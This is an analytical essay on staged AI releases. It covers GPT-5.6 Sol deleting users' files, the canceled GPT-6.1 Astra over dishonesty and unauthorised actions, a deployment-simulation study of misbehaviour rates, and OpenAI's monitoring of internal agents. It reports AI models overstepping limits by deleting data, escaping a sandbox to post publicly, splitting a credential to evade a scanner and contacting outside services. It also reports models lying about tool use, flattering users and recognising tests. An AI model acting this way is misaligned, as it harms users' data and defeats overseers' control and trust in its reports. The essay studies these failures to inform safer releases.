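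OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the largest of three versions, that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. The company wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether they also blocked legitimate work.

OpenAI's system card for the preview already warned that in programming tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published for the general release on July 9, repeats the warning and adds that the absolute rates remained low. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, a later part of the card reports that OpenAI simulated the model's use on its own programming work and found more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a category that includes deleting stored data without approval. The card also describes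 a real incident inside OpenAI in which the model ran a destructive cleanup on machines that the user had not named.

Within a week of the general release, users were reporting deleted files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the model correctly finished a task for Joey Kudish, a developer, then began a cleanup that nobody had requested. During the cleanup, a second agent working under the model started deleting files from Kudish's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. Kudish recovered them from backups. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, said the model had run destructive tests that damaged a live production database, the kind that usually holds the records of an app's customers.

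On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions happened most often when users gave Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox (a restricted area in which the agent works) or automatic review of its actions. The model tried to set up a temporary folder but mistook the home directory for it and deleted the home directory. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI also suggested a way to reduce the risk.

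Before the release, OpenAI had tested for destructive actions only by measuring whether the model could complete a task without overwriting a user's changes, so a model could do well on the test and still delete a home directory by mistake. OpenAI had previously added extra cautionary instructions to its models to help prevent overwrites, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites.

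It is unclear whether any preview partner lost files, because OpenAI does not appear to have published the partners' findings. The preview lasted only 13 days, but if it missed any deletions, the reason may have been that few sessions ran with full access and no protection. If 20 companies each had 500 programmers who ran ten sessions a day, they would have produced 1.3 million sessions in that time. If only 1% of those sessions had full access without protection, and one in 100,000 such sessions ended in a deletion, the chance of seeing even one deletion would have been about 12%. The real share of unprotected sessions could have been even smaller, because large companies often restrict what software can do on their computers, while individual developers can more easily switch the protections off.

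For the general release, the detection lag was at most a week. The repair lag is harder to determine, because Sottiaux told users which settings were dangerous but did not establish that the model had stopped making the mistake. If the warning in the preview's system card counts as recognition, OpenAI recognized the broader fault before any outside company joined the preview.

### Experts and ordinary users

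Expert partners are very good at finding faults in their own field. Participants in an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around them for many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress toward one in a brief initial session. A million casual preview users might have found nothing comparable, because few would have had the skill or patience.

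But experts use a model for a narrow range of work, and Glasswing's terms narrowed that range further. A security engineer looking for flaws in a web browser is unlikely to tell the model about thoughts of suicide. Anthropic put its tests of user well-being in an appendix to the Mythos Preview card because so few people would use the model. When Anthropic tested the new model for the public release in June, it found that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely corrected them with a new system prompt for its own chatbot, but that prompt does not protect people who use the model through another company's app.

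Businesses with early access also have their own reasons for taking part. In the Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model to update a 50-million-line program in a day, a job that would otherwise have taken a team more than two months. This is useful evidence of the model's abilities, but a company choosing customer comments for a launch has little reason to include reports of defects, such as deleted files.

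A company could get both kinds of evidence by adding a stage between expert testing and public release. After experts had attacked the safeguards, a small random group of ordinary users could try the same model, protected by misuse classifiers, automatic file backups and monitoring for destructive actions. The group should include people who use the riskier settings, since GPT-5.6 deleted files most often in those settings. Backups would not stop an agent from sending a private document to a stranger, so the company would also need to restrict what the agent can send and to whom.

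## Faults found before any outside release: staff testing and simulated deployment

A company can also catch a fault before anyone outside has used the model. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in internal tests that it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. Two months earlier, OpenAI researchers had published a way to estimate how often an unreleased model will misbehave by having it respond to real past conversations. Both methods avoid using the public as testers, but employees who work with an unfinished model can still expose other people to its mistakes.

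### The canceled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help, and that OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference on September 29. The day before the conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

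*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a story by the Journal, which had interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to the story, the model had become worse in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. These faults are worse in combination because a user who delegates a task often relies on the agent's own report to check the work. If the agent oversteps and then hides it, the user does not know there is anything to undo.

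The model had also become less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting "even when it hits friction". This trade-off is plausible because training that rewards finished tasks also rewards finding ways around obstacles, including missing permissions. OpenAI does not appear to have published an analysis of the cause.

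GPT-6.1 also had a high standard to match, because OpenAI had judged its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. That judgment rested partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks. GPT-6.1 could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had deleted users' files in July. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the case, because the scores haven't been published.

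### Who found the faults and who decided

Gangwar reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, which could mean formal evaluations, simulated tasks or employees' everyday work with the model. The phrase "higher levels of deception" suggests that OpenAI had measured a rate, which points to evaluations or a simulation, but a phrase in a news story is weak evidence. The cancellation shows that internal checks can stop a launch, but it is unclear from the public accounts which check found the faults.

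It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly but may not have made it alone. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group or the board committee that oversees safety could have taken part.

OpenAI planned to focus on making future models safer. Gangwar noted that the company could still release GPT-6.1 Astra later, but it does not appear to have done so.

### Why OpenAI stopped this model and not GPT-4o

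In April 2025 OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. Afterward it promised that faults such as deception would block a launch even if other results looked good. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of OpenAI keeping that promise, even though doing so meant giving up an improved product just before its own conference.

The decision on GPT-6.1 was probably easier than the earlier one on GPT-4o, though. GPT-4o's testers had mostly complained about tone, which is a matter of judgment, while a reviewer can check an agent's report against the record of what it did. OpenAI has not reported an A/B test in which users preferred GPT-6.1, so its researchers may not have had to argue against favorable results. Customers also had a good alternative in GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old.

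GPT-5.6 is a closer comparison. OpenAI released it in July 2026 after warning that it went beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5. GPT-6.1 had a fault of the same general kind, but OpenAI held it back. Perhaps the decline was larger this time, or the dishonesty was the deciding factor. OpenAI may also have become stricter after a summer in which GPT-5.6 deleted files and other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has not published enough to show which explanation is right, and each implies a different standard for the next borderline model.

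### How deployment simulation works

Employees can find faults in a model, but their use differs too much from the public's to show how often customers will encounter them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate that frequency from old conversations.

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in service and GPT-5.4 is the candidate to replace it. The team picks random user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, deletes everything after each one, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet listed. The team then writes fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, and another model applies them to every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast of how often that misbehavior will occur in real use. After the release, the same grader labels real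 replies so the team can check how close the forecast was.

For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train fare and then asked whether it had really checked. GPT-5.4 receives the whole exchange and answers the last question. If GPT-5.4 invents a search, the grader counts that as lying about tools.

The main advantage of simulated deployment is that testers don't have to anticipate a fault to find it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, but its users' conversations must have contained plenty of weak business plans that could have exposed the problem. A sample of real conversations also keeps common and rare requests in their real proportions, while the prompts in a typical safety test are chosen because they are difficult.

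The study covered 20 categories of misbehavior and about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The team automatically removed identifying details and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the estimates may not apply to those uses.

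### From a sampled rate to a number of cases

If the grader flags K of the N sampled replies, and the service will send M replies over some period, the expected number of cases is

M × K / N

The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would write 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000, but the rate after release was 39.0 per 100,000. For a hypothetical service that sends 10 million replies a day, the forecast rate would produce about 2,510 hateful replies a day, and the rate after release would produce 3,900.

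Chance explains only part of the gap. If the forecast came from 200,000 replies, the grader flagged about 50 of them, for a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 32 per 100,000. The real rate lies outside that range, so the simulation must have differed from real use. As with the GPT-4o A/B test, a larger sample would not have corrected this. Still, a developer who expects 2,510 cases knows that the problem will affect thousands of replies a day rather than a handful.

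### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's headline result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether misbehavior would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). These cases come from three model releases and include only types of forbidden content that OpenAI's older test also measured and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The older test, which uses prompts that had made previous models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

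The simulation was probably better, but 13 cases are too few to tell by how much. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% figure would run from about 64% to nearly 100%. For large changes across all 20 categories, including dishonest behavior, accuracy was 84%.

Forecasts of the actual rates were rougher, generally falling within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Forecast and real rates correlated strongly, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast that put the common and rare ones in the right order would correlate well.

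The most careful test involved GPT-5.4. The team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
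|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate tripled, and a developer who had seen the forecast could have investigated before the launch. For emotional reliance, the simulation forecast a slight improvement, but the real rate rose about two and a half times. That error is more worrying, given what happened to some users of GPT-4o.

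On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and worse in most of the others. This is useful for warning of changes, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. The forecasts were more accurate than estimates from the older test in 6 of 9 categories. The average difference was barely statistically significant after the team corrected an error in the older test's estimates, and Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation. The original March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative.

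The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations, so a change in users could not explain any errors. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated setup and the real service. The team estimates that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the real service perfectly. It suspects the cause was the software that generated the simulated replies, which differed from the software serving customers, and has since addressed the difference.

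Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that a simulation can discover new faults. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running an automated audit on a simulation of that launch. But this is one fairly common behavior, and the team already knew about it. The team couldn't test the method again on the GPT-5.4 launch because the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior.

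### Whether a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than it will with customers. This matters especially for deception, one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it which ones came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional evaluation, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

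The team also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was being tested. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional tests of honesty and similar traits, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure of test awareness. This large improvement over traditional tests makes sense because the user's messages are real. The model could still suspect a test without writing that down, though the transcript experiment makes this less likely because it showed that simulated conversations contain fewer signs of a test.

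### Simulating an agent's tools

Regenerating a chatbot's reply affects nothing else, but an agent reads files, runs programs and changes things. The files for an old programming task may have changed by the time the team reruns it. Letting the unreleased model work on live systems instead could cause the damage the simulation was meant to predict.

The team therefore had another model simulate the result of each tool call, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. If the new agent ran a command that the old one had run, for instance, the simulator could return the same result, including a failure if a service had been down that day.

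A judge model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. Without the extra materials, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. However, an expert might spot differences that the judge missed, and a session can look realistic and still lead to a poor forecast. GPT-5.4's estimated rates in this setup were close to those in its real internal use, which is better evidence than the judge's results. But predicting a new model's rates is harder than reproducing an old one's.

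### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has its customers' conversations, so the team repeated the method with public ones to see whether outsiders could use it. These came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Three GPT-5 models each responded to 100,000 of those conversations.

The estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to detect dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

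An outside auditor could therefore roughly rank a model's common faults without the developer's records. The comparison may favor OpenAI's models, because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT. WildChat also contains little that would help test a modern agent.

### What old conversations leave out

Past users may not resemble future ones, especially when a company adds a feature. Conversations with Google's chatbot from January 2024 would have contained few useful requests for pictures, so replaying them would have been a poor way to find Gemini's inaccurate images of the Founding Fathers. Usage also changes while a model is in use. In the GPT-5 data, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but Williams and colleagues still suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

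The new model also writes only one reply, at the end of a conversation that the old model helped to create. Bing Chat's quarrel about the year 2022 grew out of the chatbot's own earlier answers. If a calmer model had written those answers, the user would have had nothing to argue about, and a simulation might have missed the fault. It could also miss delusions that a chatbot and a user build up together over many days. In the team's early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That is reassuring for average rates, but faults that need a long conversation to develop could be too rare to affect those averages.

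Simulated deployment, like a preview, requires a very large sample to find very rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need to simulate about 30 million. The team suggests sampling risky conversations more heavily and then adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for this, which could help if the developer knows which conversations are risky.

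The grader can also make mistakes. It counts a false statement as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is false, so a model whose reasoning became less readable could appear more honest. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring of employees' use and adversarial audits.

### How staff use can harm outsiders

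Staff use avoids some of these problems because employees give the model new work and respond to what it does. But the agents they run act on real systems, and the consequences can spread beyond the company.

In an internal evaluation, the long-running model that OpenAI tested with its staff in 2026 worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

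This leak helped other contestants, but it would have been just as irreversible if the model had posted a customer's data. On another task, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, steps that could each look harmless alone.

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI's internal agents can reach some company systems and inspect the code behind its safeguards. A misbehaving agent could use that knowledge to avoid detection. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in March reviewed sessions after they had ended, too late to prevent any damage it found.

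After pausing the long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that could interrupt a session and tested it by replaying some of the earlier incidents. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one missed case, however, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks after it restored access.

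Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised the pause but did not accept monitoring as a lasting solution if models keep trying to escape their restrictions. The objection is fair because a more capable model could also become better at avoiding the monitor. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, but it has not published enough to show how much of the improvement came from that training.

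Outside testers have seen little of this stage. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that they have mostly examined models through external interfaces, while many of the risks depend on how developers use the models internally. It recommends giving independent assessors access similar to an employee's, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

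### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

In November 2026 OpenAI described a rule that treats staff use as a separate release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employees' everyday work, and another before it goes to customers. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company considers staff use a major increase in risk because the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure.

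Before giving employees a model, OpenAI tests whether it gets around security restrictions and replays past Codex sessions to see how it tends to behave. It also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Once employees have the model, OpenAI monitors everything it generates, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside. Before the public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and checks the warnings from staff use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

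The rule gives OpenAI two clear stopping points, but the company still judges its own evidence. Its safety advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The report gives no error rate or other fixed threshold at which a model fails.

Some faults also cause trouble before the first review. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation. On September 20, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day news of GPT-6.1's cancellation broke, that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced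 training run of this kind. The company has also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

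## How much harm staging prevented

No customer ever used GPT-6.1 Astra, so its faults could not harm any of them. The effect of a staged release is harder to judge because some people do encounter the fault. Nobody can observe how much more harm would have occurred if everyone had received the model at once, but a rough estimate is possible. Holding the sycophantic GPT-4o update at 1% of users could have prevented almost all of the harm or none of it, depending on how OpenAI responded to what those users experienced.

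### A simple model of harm

Let N be the number of people who have the faulty version, u the number of times each of them uses it while the fault is live, r the chance that a use produces the fault, and s the average severity of the harm when it does. The expected harm is

N × u × r × s

The harm prevented is this figure for an immediate full release, minus the total for all the stages of the actual release.

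Developers know N and u from their own records but seldom publish both. Microsoft published partial figures for Bing Chat. *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) reported that more than a million people had joined the preview by February 22. In its first-month post, Microsoft counted more than 45 million chats, at roughly three per session. If use grew over the month, the ten days before the turn limit contained at most a third of those chats, or about 5 million sessions. Microsoft also wrote that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so at most about 50,000 sessions in those ten days were that long. The fault was most likely to appear in these long sessions, but most of them were probably harmless.

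The fault's rate, r, is usually unknown. Microsoft, for example, published no rate for hostile replies. The simulation study by Williams and colleagues is unusual in giving measured rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior, but the team aimed to detect new kinds only at rates of about 0.003% or higher. A fault just below that threshold could appear nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

Estimates of severity are mostly guesses, because there is no agreed way to compare an insult from Bing with praise for someone who has stopped taking medication. An average can also hide the few cases that matter most.

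If people use the model equally often in both scenarios, and the fault is equally common and severe, the share of harm prevented depends only on how many people had the faulty version and for how many days. These assumptions fail when the early users are unusual. A security engineer in a restricted preview is less likely than a lonely teenager to be harmed by a sycophantic chatbot, so the preview may involve even less harm than its size suggests, but it is also less likely to reveal the problem.

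### GPT-4o and a hypothetical hold at 1%

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI, and the faulty update was live for roughly four days. That makes about 2 billion person-days of access. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of users for those four days, about 5 million people would have had it, for 20 million person-days.

Suppose that each person had five conversations in those four days and that one conversation in 10,000 encouraged a dangerous decision. At those rates, which are invented, the full release would have produced 250,000 such conversations and the hold 2,500. Some weekly users would not have opened ChatGPT during those four days, but that lowers both totals by the same proportion.

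The saving depends on OpenAI stopping the release. Let q be the chance that it would have done so because of what happened during the hold. If it did not stop, everyone would have received the update and the same four days of full exposure would have followed. The expected number of person-days, in millions, is

20 + (1 − q) × 2,000

If q is zero, the total is 2,020 million, so the hold causes 1% more harm than an immediate release would have. If q is 50%, the hold prevents about half of the harm, and if q is 100%, it prevents 99%.

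OpenAI had already run something similar, an A/B test that gave the update to a small number of users. They liked it, and OpenAI decided to launch because of those favorable signals. With the measures OpenAI was using, q was therefore close to zero, and a second test of the same kind would probably have had the same result. If OpenAI had graded a sample of answers for flattery, q could have been much higher.

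It is less clear whether complaints alone would have been enough. If one user in 100,000 posted an absurd reply, a full release would have produced 5,000 posts, and a rollout held at 1% of users would have produced 50. Fifty scattered posts are easy to mistake for routine complaints, especially if the people who wrote them did not know they had a new version.

A smaller group can also take longer to generate a warning. Suppose OpenAI needed a fixed number of complaints to recognize the fault, and every bad reply was equally likely to lead to one. The average number of bad replies before recognition would then be the same at any stage size, because 1% of users would take 100 times as long to produce them. The hold would reduce harm only during the repair. If detection took three of the four days and repair took one, the hold would prevent about 25% of the harm, even if OpenAI stopped the release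 as soon as it recognized the fault.

The 99% figure assumes instead that OpenAI would have recognized the problem just as soon with the hold in place. The true figure is probably between the two, since OpenAI may have spent part of the delay deciding how serious the flattery was rather than waiting for more complaints.

### What publicity adds to a small preview

Publicity can allow a defect to be detected after far fewer bad replies, because one transcript in a newspaper can have more influence than thousands of private complaints. It also warns people who have never used the product.

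Bing Chat's preview is the best example. According to Fortune (2023), Kevin Roose had a two-hour conversation with the chatbot on a Tuesday night, and The New York Times put the story on its front page. Microsoft capped conversations three days after Roose's session. Other journalists were also in the preview, including a technology reporter whom the chatbot compared to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*. By contrast, Deepa Gupta's complaint about the unpublicized test in India led to no visible action in the 76 days before the preview opened.

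The waitlist kept many people away from the fault. Thurrott's *Microsoft Acknowledges Feedback on its New Bing AI Chatbot* reported that "millions" were still waiting after the first week. A week later, Microsoft had let in only a little over a million people, so more than half of those who wanted access probably did not have it when the worst conversations occurred, though they could still read about them. This is close to an ideal use of a preview, because relatively few people were exposed to the fault and some of them were very good at drawing attention to it.

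But faults that make a good story get more publicity, and publicity helps less in an A/B test, where users may not know they are using anything new.

A developer can also keep expanding a preview after bad publicity. Five days after imposing the cap, Microsoft opened the chatbot to preview members on phones and in Skype, its messaging service. Members could add it to group chats, where friends who had never joined the waitlist would also see its replies. The cap made this less risky than it would have been a week earlier, but the expansion exposed more people to any remaining fault.

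### The episodes compared

The table compares ten episodes. A stage prevents harm only if the fault occurs among its users, someone notices it, and someone able to stop the release does so. The sixth column shows which condition was not met.

| Episode and stage | Exposure | Detection lag | Repair lag | Who found the fault | What failed | Did staging reduce exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
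| Bing Chat, 2023: test in India, then limited preview | Over 1 million people by February 22 | At most 8 days in the preview | About 2 days to the turn limit | Users and journalists | Noticing in India, and perhaps acting | Yes, through the waitlist |
| AI Overviews, 2024: opt-in trial, then US release | Hundreds of millions had access | At most 16 days after release | Partly fixed within days; glue answer lasted into June | A trial volunteer, then the public | Acting on dangerous answers in the trial | Little |
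| Apple's news summaries, 2024: beta, then release | Unknown; recent devices only | 46 days from release to the BBC's complaint | 34 days to the suspension | Testers, then the BBC | Acting | Little |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024: no known outside stage | Unknown; most countries | At most about 20 days | About 1 day | Users | No early stage to catch it | No |
| GPT-4o update, 2025: A/B test, then release | Up to 500 million weekly users | About 3 days | About 2 days | Users, after doubts from staff | Noticing in the test; acting on staff doubts | No |
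| Grok update, 2025: no known early stage | Unknown | Within 16 hours | Within the same 16 hours | Users of X | No early stage to catch it | No |
| Tesla's driving software, 2021: beta group | 11,728 cars | About half a day | Hours to disable functions; fix began the next day | Drivers | None | Yes |
| Claude routing error, 2025: small share of traffic, by accident | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | Weeks | Fault lasted 30 days in total | Users helped Anthropic isolate it | Noticing | At first, but it also hid the fault |
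| GPT-5.6, 2026: preview with about 20 companies | Unknown | At most a week after general release | Unclear | OpenAI's tests, then users | Acting, and perhaps occurring in the preview | No evidence that it did |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: staff testing | No customers | Unpublished | No public repair needed | OpenAI's researchers | None | Yes, for customers |

The lags are not strictly comparable, since some begin with a general release and others with a preview, but slow recognition often accounts for most of the delay. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people 21 days after launch, about a day after publicly acknowledging the problem. Stopping immediately after the acknowledgment would have saved about one day, whereas noticing the fault a week after launch would have saved nearly two weeks.

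In half of these episodes, somebody had described the fault or a closely related one before the wider release: Bing Chat, AI Overviews, Apple's summaries, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6. A larger or longer early stage would have helped little in these cases unless it had also changed how the company responded to the warning.

### Fast repairs and complete repairs

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed an early framework for responding when a released AI model turns out to be dangerous. It groups the measures into restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its abilities or features, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. They recommended preparing these measures and deciding who could use them before anything went wrong. They wrote mainly about catastrophic risks, but the same measures work for ordinary faults.

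Complete repairs often take longer than partial ones, so a developer should usually apply a quick partial repair before a slow, thorough one. If the complete repair takes T days and the quick one immediately removes a share g of the fault, the remaining exposure is equivalent to (1 − g) × T days of the full fault. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt about two days before it finished rolling back the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the new prompt removed half of the flattery. It would then have prevented the equivalent of one day of full exposure.

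**Limits on use** are among the fastest repairs because the model stays the same. Microsoft's five-turn cap was what O'Brien and colleagues call a session reset, and it did nothing about hostility within those five turns. Microsoft defended the cap by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations reached 50 messages. The second figure is weak evidence that the cap affected few conversations, because a conversation of 12 messages would also have exceeded it. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a backlash on social media, and Microsoft began loosening the limit within days.

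A **system prompt change** is about as fast and can target one behavior without affecting long conversations. But its effect is hard to predict, because the trained habit remains and the prompt only counteracts it. It works best when a prompt caused the fault. For example, Anthropic had instructed Claude Code to keep its answers short, and could fully reverse that change by deleting the instruction.

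Switching off a function is the most certain fix when the fault is confined to that function. Gemini could not produce inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers while its ability to generate images of people was switched off, but users also lost every harmless use of that ability for six months. This fix is less useful for a fault like sycophancy, which can appear in any conversation.

A rollback undoes every change in the faulty version, so the developer doesn't need to know which one caused the problem. It tends to take longer than a prompt change because the developer has to move traffic without overloading its servers. It also brings back any faults in the earlier version, which for GPT-4o was also sycophantic.

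Shutting down the whole model is more drastic. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. They worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models once customers had built on them. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours of complaints from paying users, which suggests the worry was justified.

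A US bill would require AI companies to be able to switch off, slow down or pause their models at all times, according to an August 2026 news report reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In most of the episodes above, the company already had that ability but was slow to see a reason to use it.

### Downloaded weights and dependent customers

All of these repairs require the developer to control the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model independently. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a corrected version, but it can't change the copies that others already have. Each user decides whether to install the correction, and someone who likes the faulty behavior has no reason to, so the repair lag effectively has no upper limit.

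In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Sam Altman wrote, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI's Aidan Clark also said "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues likewise excluded open models from their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

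A developer can stage an open-weight release by offering the model only through its own servers before publishing the weights. This would catch some ordinary faults while they can still be fixed. But publishing the weights is irreversible, so the hosted stage has to be long enough to reveal any fault the developer could not tolerate permanently.

One advantage of downloaded weights is that nobody can change the model without the user's knowledge. Customers of a hosted model lack this protection. For example, a company's program might send invoices to a model and expect answers in a precise format. If the developer replaces the model, even with a better one, and the new model adds a few words of explanation, the program can break.

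In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite an earlier finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They also gave 25 programming tasks to seven Claude models, repeating each task three to five times. Some newer models failed formatting tasks that an older one had completed, and one returned JavaScript when the task required Python. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The team suspected an unannounced change by Anthropic, but chance is also a plausible explanation, because the trial was small and the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

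Chishti and colleagues recommend that customers write down what they need from a model, test each requirement separately, and adopt an update only if it passes. For example, a customer might require that 95% of generated database code pass its tests and that every structured answer have exactly the right format. This is sensible, but it protects a customer only if the developer keeps the old version available long enough for the customer to run the tests, which may not be possible in an emergency rollback.

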